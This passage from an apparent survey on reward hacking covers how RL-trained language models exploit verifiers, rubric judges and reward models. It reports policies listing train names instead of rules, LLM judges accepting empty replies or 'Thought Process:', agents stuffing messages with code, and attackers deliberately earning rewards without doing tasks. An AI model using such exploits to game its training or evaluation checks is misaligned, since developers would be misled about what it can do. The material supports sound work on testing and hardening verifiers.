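Isomorphic perturbation testing exposes this shortcut by checking the same answer against two versions of the puzzle. The second version renames every train and car, so that train0 becomes t1, but keeps the colours and other attributes. The two versions are logically equivalent, so a rule about red cars works on both, but a list that mentions train0 fails on the second because no train there has that name. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original and fails on the renamed version. The test requires only one more run of the checker and no access to the model's weights or reasoning.

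They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty, with 250 puzzles per tier. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Solved with a real rule, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
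| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5-nano took the shortcut on 74% of the hardest puzzles and found a real rule for only 3%. Under the usual verifier, it would have scored about 77% on them, well ahead of GPT-5 at about 50%. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 83 at high. Some answers disguised the list as a rule that named individual cars.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning against verifiers, but the comparison between models supports this less firmly than their abstract suggests. None of the models without such training took shortcuts, but neither did two OLMo-3 models that had it. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, did take shortcuts. For the closed models, the training method is an assumption.

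In a controlled experiment, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. With the usual verifier, the nominal reward and the reward on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward on renamed puzzles then levelled off while the nominal reward kept climbing, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 on a 10-point scale. With the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

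That second run cannot rule out other exploits, because the same check supplied both the training reward and the reference. Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A rule that fits the given trains by coincidence, perhaps because all the eastbound ones are short, passes both the original and the renamed version. The method also requires a change that is certain not to affect whether an answer is correct. Such a change is easy to find for a logic puzzle but much harder to find for medical advice, where changing a patient's age may change the right answer.

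### Panels of judges and the rubric study

When no program can check the output, researchers usually compare the verifier's judgments with those of a panel of stronger language models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel to distinguish a judge that applies the rubric badly from a rubric that omits something important. These two problems look alike in a reward curve.

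In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a single judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses with the same rubrics but played no part in training, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward came from the judging.

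Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In medicine, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts were too generous and 6.8% were too strict. These errors partly cancel, so if every criterion had the same weight, the weak judge's score would be only 3.5 points above the panel's, although 17.1% of its verdicts were wrong by the panel's standard.

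To follow the runs, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what each policy had just learned. At every checkpoint, 25 steps apart, they took the criteria that the training judge had credited since the previous checkpoint and asked how many the whole panel rejected. With $w$ as a criterion's weight, $N = 1$ if its credit is new, and $B = 1$ if all three panel members reject it,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,B}{\sum w\,N}$$

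Under the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points.

The same difference appeared on HealthBench, which neither the training judge nor the panel scored. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Another study in Gupta and Joshi's survey similarly found that judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

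The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, but of the same kinds. In 36.0% of 53,447 cases, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response did not say. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a related topic in place of a specific claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the trained policies with the original model without using the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when marking by rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without one. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

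The rubrics may explain this, since about 90.2% of their weight rewarded a response for including something and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. With a better judge, overall quality still fell, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science.

The size of that preference for the original model is somewhat uncertain. Even without a rubric, the judges' prompt favoured certain answers by instructing them to score conciseness and to rank a short, accurate response above a longer one with several errors. Each configuration also had only one training run. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the prompt and is the more serious finding.

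### Correlated judges and fooled references

The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria each, so marking 300 responses with a panel of three judges takes roughly 23,000 verdicts per checkpoint. They therefore also tried a measure that needs no judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric included in its instructions, then computed how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, so it could indicate when to stop. But the measure treats the rubric as the standard, so it cannot detect a bad rubric.

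Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. Better methods of combining their verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

The rubric study has the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with human experts using macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy on passes and on fails. Individual panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while the panel's unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, so combining the members did not improve on the best one. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel was therefore about as accurate as the strong judge, and when the two disagreed, either could have been wrong. The weak judge scored only 76.3 and 74.5,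 so the panel's disagreements with it are stronger evidence that it made errors.

A policy can also learn to fool the reference. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained policies against judges that reason before giving a verdict. The resulting outputs also misled the more trusted gold judge, winning 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. When this happens, nominal and reference reward rise together, so the measured gap between them stays small while the gap between nominal reward and performance on the intended task grows. Scaling-law experiments avoid this problem by treating one reward model, the gold model, as correct by definition. They can do this only because nobody needs their policies to do a real task.

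The remaining option is human adjudication, which is slow. The expert comparison in the rubric study required about 3,200 marks per subject to cover 100 prompts. Experts also disagree with one another, and the panel's agreement with them was within the range that human markers reach on similar rubrics. Human labels also contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on steps in mathematical solutions. It therefore makes sense to spend human time on outputs where the verifier and the reference disagree, and on a random sample of those where they agree, because errors that both share would otherwise go undetected.

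### Distances between reward functions

All these measurements concern particular outputs. Separate theoretical work compares whole reward functions, with the aim of bounding the regret before anyone trains a policy. It uses the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and earns a reward at each step.

A useful distance between two reward functions must first remove differences that don't affect how they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 100, for example, changes all the numbers but not the ranking, so a developer learns little by subtracting one function from the other.

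Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It removes potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. The agent in effect receives a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the best policy does not change. If $C$ is the operation that removes shaping, the distance is

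$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \operatorname{corr}(C(r),\, C(r^*))}{2}}$$

The correlation ignores scale and constant shifts. The distance ranges from 0, for rewards that always favour the same policies, to 1, for opposite rewards. The user chooses the distribution of transitions over which to compute the distance, called the coverage distribution.

EPIC comes with an upper bound on regret for a policy that is optimal under the nominal reward:

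$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert r^*\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

The constant $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution predicts the behaviour of optimised policies. If some transition is 50 times as frequent under an optimised policy as under the coverage distribution, $K$ must be at least 50.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances that remove shaping and scale before comparing reward functions. They also remove any redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. Unlike EPIC, this requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions.

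In return, STARC gives guarantees in both directions. If the nominal reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, the true loss in moving from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ satisfies

$$R^*(\pi_1) - R^*(\pi_2) \le U\,\bigl(\max_\pi R^*(\pi) - \min_\pi R^*(\pi)\bigr)\,d$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ a constant for the environment. There is also a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such move really would be costly. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC gives neither guarantee in this form, because its bound depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve.

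Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the comparable STARC metric. Estimating these distances from samples is less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimate was about 0.90 for two reward functions whose actual distance was zero, although the method still ranked the candidate reward functions sensibly.

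Both distances require the true reward, which developers lack for most language-model tasks. Gleave and colleagues point out that the triangle inequality lets developers use a reference verifier instead. A verifier's EPIC distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the reference plus the reference's own distance from the true reward. Matching the reference more closely reduces only the first term.

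### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

A stricter standard would require that raising nominal reward never lowers true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$R(\pi) < R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad R^*(\pi) > R^*(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If its proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom,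 the pair is unhackable so long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

The safe case disappears if the robot can act at random, because the nominal reward can then rank a worse policy above a better one. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else earns a nominal reward of 0.6 and has a true value of 0.6. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time earns a nominal reward of only 0.5 but has a true value of 1.5.

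This is an instance of a general theorem that two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so small changes in those frequencies can expose any disagreement between the rankings. The result also holds if we consider only policies that score well on the nominal reward.

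Skalse and colleagues reached a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies, showing that useful unhackable pairs of reward functions exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by excluding certain degenerate sets. But the fact that some safe reward exists does not guarantee that a given verifier is safe.

A reward model can be accurate on its data and still lead to a policy with large regret, usually because optimisation changes the distribution of outputs. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch. Their paper, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low worst-case regret, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every data distribution. It also shows that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting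 policy.

### A verifier that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs

Suppose a policy answers 20% of its tasks correctly. The verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one except those that contain a certain phrase. At the start, one output in 10,000 contains the phrase, so an audit of 1,000 outputs would miss the fault about nine times in ten.

If training makes the phrase more common and the policy's other outputs stay as they were, the rewards change as follows.

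| Outputs with the phrase | Nominal reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2001 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The verifier's code never changes, but its error rate rises from 0.01% to 100%. If some policy could have solved every task, the final regret is 1, the maximum.

The formal distances give little warning of divergence when a developer estimates them from the starting outputs. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for a reward that depends only on the final state, EPIC reduces to a plain correlation between the two rewards. A verifier that scores only finished outputs is such a reward. Here the correlation is 0.9997 and the EPIC distance is about 0.012, which looks excellent.

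The regret bound still holds, but it is now too loose to be useful. The final policy produces the phrase 10,000 times as often as the starting policy, so $K$ is at least 10,000 and the bound is roughly 900, even though regret cannot exceed 1. A comparable STARC metric, weighted by the starting outputs, gives a distance of about 0.025. Since regret can reach 1, the metric's constant $U$ must be at least 40, and a rarer phrase would require a larger $U$.

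### How far the theorems apply to language models

Most of these theorems assume finite sets of states and actions. Language models with a limit on output length satisfy this in principle, since they have a finite, though enormous, number of possible outputs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that many training methods simplify the problem by treating the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. In that one-step setting, removing shaping amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward, much as GRPO subtracts each group's average.

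The theory is also consistent with the earlier finding that policies tolerate random errors. As long as Youden's J is positive, such errors only rescale the expected reward and shift it by a constant. The nominal and true rewards then rank all policies identically, and the distance between them is zero even if the verifier is wrong 30% of the time.

By contrast, a single error that depends on the particular output is enough to make a verifier hackable. Suppose a verifier accepts the correct answer to a task and one wrong answer, but rejects another wrong answer. A policy that gives the correct answer half the time and the rejected one otherwise earns a nominal reward and a true reward of 0.5 each. A policy that gives the accepted wrong answer 60% of the time and the rejected one otherwise earns a nominal reward of 0.6 and a true reward of zero. Since almost every real verifier has some such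 error, knowing that a verifier is hackable does not help a developer choose between verifiers.

The definition also does not depend on whether training would ever find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is conservative and suggest studying when limited optimisation of a hackable reward is safe. Restricting the set of policies can make the definition practical. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to only two policies, the optimised policy and a reference policy. The nominal reward is then hackable only if one policy scores higher than the other on it but lower on the true reward. A developer can check this by training the policy and scoring both policies with a good reference verifier.

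A KL penalty offers limited protection against the worst case. Shifting entirely to outputs that initially had a probability of 1 in 10,000 requires a KL divergence of $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats. With the coefficient of 0.01 that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.09, while the phrase receives a reward of 1 on a task the policy cannot solve.

The penalty gives more protection on tasks the policy can already solve. At the exact optimum for a single task, the probabilities of all accepted outputs grow by the same factor, so these outputs keep their original proportions. If 20% of the starting outputs are correct and 0.01% contain the phrase, correct answers still outnumber outputs with the phrase by 2,000 to 1. Outputs with the phrase would outnumber correct answers only on tasks where correct answers were rarer at the start. But real training updates one set of parameters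 for all tasks, and a habit that is rewarded on the hardest tasks can spread to the rest. The "python" trigger spread this way, although the policies it ruined could solve about a fifth of their problems at the start.

Treating the task as a single step fits worst for agents that use tools over many steps. Their actions change files and other parts of the environment, so the transitions matter. A reward for intermediate steps can differ from the true one through harmless shaping or in a way that changes which behaviour is best. EPIC and STARC are designed to distinguish these cases, but computing them for such an agent would require a trusted reward for every step, and reference verifiers for long tasks usually judge only the final result.

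## Testing with constructed right and wrong answers

Reference verifiers take effort to obtain and are sometimes wrong. For many tasks, a developer can start without one by constructing outputs that are certain to be right or wrong and running the verifier on them. If the answer to a problem is 180, the developer knows without a judge that 181 is wrong. This way of testing a verifier takes the fewest resources, because it needs no training and often no language model. When a program generates such test inputs in bulk, software engineers call it fuzzing.

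### Building the test cases

The developer starts from seed tasks with trusted answers, such as "What is 12 × 15?", and uses a program to mutate each answer. Some mutations keep the answer correct, such as writing 180 as "180.0" or adding a space after it. These test for false negatives. Others make the answer wrong, for instance by adding one to it or by mentioning 180 before giving a final answer of 190. These test for false positives. The test set should also contain null outputs, which are responses that don't address the task, such as an empty response, a single punctuation mark, a generic opening sentence or a good answer to a different question.

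Some mutations are harder to classify. For example, 360/2 equals 180, but it should fail if the task asked for a simplified answer. The developer has to decide such cases before the test to know which verdicts are errors.

The program then gives each output to the verifier under test and to a reference verifier, and records both verdicts. This is called differential testing. If the tested verifier accepts an output that the reference rejects, the developer may have found an exploit. The opposite disagreement may be a false negative. Someone has to read the disagreements, because the fault can lie in either verifier or in the test case.

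*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) includes a case of the last kind. Each task removes a condition from a theorem, and the model must find a counterexample to what remains. One theorem was still true without the condition, but the verifier required a counterexample and rejected the model's correct answer that none existed. The error came to light because one of the paper's authors checked rejections as well as acceptances, confirming 74 of 76 rejections and 99 of 101 acceptances.

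### Fuzzing verifiers with planted bugs

Ray's study, the source of the buggy maths verifier described earlier, applies this procedure to three kinds of verifier. The first checks answers to simple arithmetic, the second checks tool calls (a model's choice of tool and arguments, written in a text format called JSON), and the third tests short Python functions. Ray planted 11 bugs across them, all easy for a programmer to introduce by accident. The table gives average false-positive rates over ten runs with different random seeds.

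| Verifier | Planted bugs | Outputs per run | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number anywhere; requires no final-answer marker; ignores contradictory final answers; tolerates nearby values | 120 wrong, 80 right | 83.2% |
| JSON tool calls | Checks only that the required fields exist; ignores extra fields; misses duplicate fields; picks JSON out of surrounding text | 500 wrong | 86.9% |
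| Code | Runs only the visible tests; accepts printed text; has no time limit | 100 wrong | 55.7% |

Ray added the checks one at a time to find out which ones made the stricter versions of these verifiers reject every wrong output. For mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83.3% to 23.3%. Checking for contradictions then changed nothing, and a tighter numerical comparison brought the rate to zero. For code, checking returned values instead of printed text cut the rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests brought it to zero. The JSON verifier needed all five of its fixes. Checking the tool's name cut its rate from 87.4% to 74.8%, and checking the arguments cut it to 37.4%. Rejecting extra fields, duplicate fields and surrounding text then lowered it to 24.8%, 12.4% and zero, respectively.

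A fix that changes nothing in such a sequence may still be useful, because an earlier fix may already have caught the same outputs. The size of each drop also depends on the test set. Ray lists eight kinds of JSON mutation, and four of the five fixes each removed 62 or 63 of the 500 cases, about an eighth. The rates therefore seem to reflect how many cases of each kind the generator produced. They can be used to identify bugs, but not to estimate how often a policy would trigger them.

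The same caution applies to the number of queries needed to find an exploit. Ray ran 100 independent searches per verifier over a fixed pool of response templates, with only the reward as feedback. Within two queries, 94 of the maths searches and 98 of the JSON searches had found an exploit, and within four queries all of them had. The searches found no exploits in the strict verifiers. But if 86.9% of the pool's JSON outputs were exploits, as in the main test, two random draws would include at least one 98.3% of the time. The search was fast because exploits were so common in the pool, and a language model's own outputs may contain far fewer.

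In a separate test modelled on HumanEval, a verifier that used visible tests and printed text accepted all 16 wrong programs, while one with hidden tests rejected them all. Both accepted the four correct programs. Four correct programs are too few to reveal much about false negatives, since a verifier that rejected half of all correct programs would still accept all four one time in 16.

The study relies on toy tasks, and the same person planted the bugs and wrote the mutations, so the mutations were bound to target those bugs. Rewording the test outputs barely changed the results, but the reworded outputs exploited the same bugs. The JSON and code tests contained no correct outputs, so a program that rejected everything would have matched the strict verifier's perfect score.

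Ray's optimisation experiments share a limitation with the isomorphic verifier's training run. The strict verifier was also the standard of correctness, so the gap had to be zero when the search maximised the strict verifier's reward, whatever faults that verifier had.

### Correct answers that checkers reject

Xin's audit of mathematics checkers tests for false negatives, which Ray's tests mostly do not cover. It starts from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and applies 43 transformations. Some leave the mathematical meaning unchanged, so any rejection is certainly an error. Others change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to the answer. For a third group, such as adding a unit or the words "The answer is", the correct verdict depends on what the checker is supposed to accept, and Xin does not count those rejections as errors.

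The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Hugging Face, which maintains the Math-Verify library, had earlier reported about 94% for one evaluation tool and blamed the remainder on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. But Xin found that spaces and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the wrongful rejections in Math-Verify's default LaTeX setting. Removing a trailing full stop or line break before comparing answers would prevent many of these.

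The figures in this range are not directly comparable, because Xin scores each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it claims to handle. The last column below gives estimated acceptance on the full set of 31,266 rewrites, using the rejection rates Xin gives for the excluded kinds.

| Checker | Rewrites scored | Accepted | Verdict returned | Accepted, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 100% | 87% |
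| SymPy cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 100% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 100% | 42% |

On the full set, the string normaliser loses its lead over the cascade, which tries exact matching, then numerical comparison, then SymPy, a symbolic algebra library. The normaliser rejects every rewritten set and unreduced fraction, but Xin leaves both forms out of its score because it isn't designed to handle them. That is a fair way to judge the code. The full set is a better guide to what a policy would face, at least if the task allows those forms, because the policy loses the reward whenever the checker rejects a correct answer, even in a form the checker doesn't support.

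In training, a checker could reject correct answers at a different rate from either figure, because models do not write all these variants equally often. Studies of real outputs still find many wrongful rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 model responses that checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct.

### Reporting acceptance and coverage

A verifier that rejects everything has a false-positive rate of zero, so a developer also needs to measure acceptance and coverage. Acceptance is the share of all test outputs that the verifier accepts. Coverage is the share on which it returns a verdict, instead of crashing, running out of time or failing to read the output. Ray reported both after running some of the test outputs through three existing open-source validators.

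| Validator | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Acceptance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 50% | 90% |
| SymPy-based checker | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 40% | 76% |
| jsonschema | 0 of 80 | none in the test | 0% | 0% |

Coverage shows that jsonschema could not read any of the 80 outputs, so its lack of false positives is not evidence that it can recognise a bad tool call. Math-Verify's ten false positives were all responses that mentioned the right value in a sentence without marking it as the final answer. Accepting them is a fault only if the task required a marked answer.

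Ray treats the SymPy-based checker's lower acceptance rate as a drawback of its strictness. In this test, though, it accepted all 40 right outputs, so the whole drop in acceptance came from rejecting the ten false positives. The 24 outputs it could not read were all wrong. A test with more varied correct answers might have shown that it fails to accept some of them, as Xin's test did for the SymPy cascade. The cascade was right about every equivalent rewrite it judged but returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, including all the sets and unreduced fractions. If the training code gives no reward when a checker crashes, a crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection, but to fix it a developer would have to repair the parser instead of loosening the comparison.

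Totals can also hide a fault that affects only some inputs. The cascade accepts answers that are off by one when the true answer is 10,000 or more, and this appears in the total as a false-positive rate of 16.0%. That figure depends only on how many large answers were in the test set, and it would have been zero if all the true answers had been below 10,000.

False positives and false negatives also need separate figures, because the random-noise experiments suggested that they may not be equally harmful in training. Arunkumar and colleagues tested seven degraded verifiers. In their original experiment, the damage across four of these verifiers grew with the error measured before training, and it grew 2.3 times as steeply when the verifier was too lenient as when it was too strict.

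### Null outputs and language-model judges

Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Testing a verifier with null outputs is a simple way to expose this tendency to accept wrong answers.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the problem through the collapse mentioned earlier, in which nearly every output became "Thought Process:". Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

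Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges with ten such strings. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were openings in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The questions came from five datasets, three of them mathematical. The table also shows how well each judge agreed with human markers on ordinary responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

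| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one dataset | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| Zhao's retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. The agreement test could not reveal this because it used ordinary responses to the questions, which rarely consist of one word. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement with humans would therefore not have known about the problem.

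The highest rate matters more than the average because a policy needs only one string that works. General-Verifier, a model built for checking answers, accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of problems from the AIME competition but never accepted a full stop on those problems. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems but on none in a multi-subject set. Either judge could easily have passed a test that used only two or three strings on one dataset.

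Small changes to the prompt had large effects. When Zhao and colleagues left out the question and showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, its average false-positive rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts raised its false-positive rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. A null-output test is therefore valid only if it uses the exact prompt and voting method that training will use.

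The smallest Qwen judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest null outputs in its family, but its kappa was only 0.10, so its low false-positive rate is weak evidence that it judges well. Zhao and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model to reduce false positives without losing accuracy. They used 160,000 ordinary judgements plus 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions, which they labelled as wrong. Those sentences included none of the ten test strings, so the retrained model's near-zero false-positive rate on the strings suggests that it learned more than a list of banned phrases. Gupta and Joshi note that this model has been tested only offline. The other judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may reject these strings while accepting others.

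### Matched pairs for reward models

Reward models return a score with no pass mark, so a constructed test has to compare two responses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark built from 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses. A reward model passes a pair if it gives the good response the higher score. A model that scored at random would pass about half the pairs.

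For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys prepared questions and good answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to contain one particular flaw, such as fake authority or a missing step in the reasoning, while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark and cover general requests. Their flawed responses answer a different question or hide errors behind polished writing. Together, the pairs cover 13 kinds of flaw.

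Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 pairs set aside for testing. Results on particular flaws were sometimes much worse than these averages. GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, passed every pair in one of the reasoning categories but only 21.4% of the pairs in which the flaw was the removal of appropriate caveats. Training against that model would probably teach a policy to sound more certain than it should. Larger models were not reliably better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, had a lower average than two much smaller ones.

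In the professional pairs, the flawed response was on average only 1% longer than the good one. This stops a general preference for length from distorting the results, but these pairs therefore cannot be used to detect that preference, which is one of the easiest for a policy to exploit. To test for it, a developer would need separate pairs that differ only in padding.

### Unit tests for an agent's verifier

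The same method works for agents that carry out tasks over many steps, where the test cases are sequences of actions. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated phone apps to send messages, change calendar entries and so on. For each task, human annotators specified the smallest set of changes that would complete it, and the verifier compares the agent's changes with this set. The verifier requires exact matches for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses a language model to judge whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent.

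Froger and colleagues tested this verifier by altering the annotators' action sequences in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, then checking whether its verdicts were correct. They point out that these tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and that an altered sequence may not resemble anything an agent would do, so they also labelled 450 real agent runs by hand. The verifier agreed with the labels on 98% of the runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were successful. A language model that judged whole runs from a list of criteria agreed with the labels on only 72%, and 53% of the runs it accepted were successful.

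When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the policy still found an exploit in search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user. The policy learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated strings of code. The language model that compared messages accepted one in which the agent claimed to have counted the user's calendar events but gave a long string of meaningless template commands instead of the answer.

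The high agreement on the 450 runs is consistent with this, because those runs may have been scored with a later version, and agents that had never been rewarded for such messages were unlikely to write them. The altered action sequences would have exposed the fault only if someone had thought to put code in a message. After the policy revealed the exploit, Froger and colleagues added the same message-style check to every task, and they report that it prevented further reward hacking in their follow-up experiments.

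## Searching for exploits with an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker is usually a language model instructed to earn the reward without doing the task. It looks for exploits that nobody thought to include in a constructed test, such as the code-filled messages in Gaia2. It tries something, studies the verifier's response or code, and tries again. This lets it focus on whatever seems weak in a particular verifier, which a fixed test set can't do because it gives every verifier the same outputs.

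### What an attack success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that earn the reward without doing the task. It depends not only on the verifier but also on the attacker's strength, what the attacker can see, how many attempts it gets, and who confirms that a rewarded output is an exploit.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, varied the first two on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work such as configuring a server. Three models attacked each task under three conditions: no help, descriptions of publicly documented exploits, or the verifier's code. The table gives success rates per attempt on the unrepaired tasks.

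| Attacker | No help | Published exploits | Verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

Without help, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded a third as often as Opus 5, but once it could read the verifier's code, it did about as well as GPT-5.6-Sol. This is a reason to give the attacker more access than the policy will have. A policy in training gets far more attempts than any attacker, and reading the code can make up for some of the attempts the attacker lacks.

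Published exploits were a less reliable aid to attackers. On 53 tasks from KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, providing these exploits lowered Opus 5's success rate from 93.1% to 67.9% and Gemini's from 50.9% to 27.7%. The attackers may have used their attempts on methods that did not suit the task. A developer who tests only with known exploits could therefore miss exploits that an unguided attacker would find.

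An attacker can also use gradients, which show how the score would change with each small change to the input, but computing them requires access to the verifier's weights.

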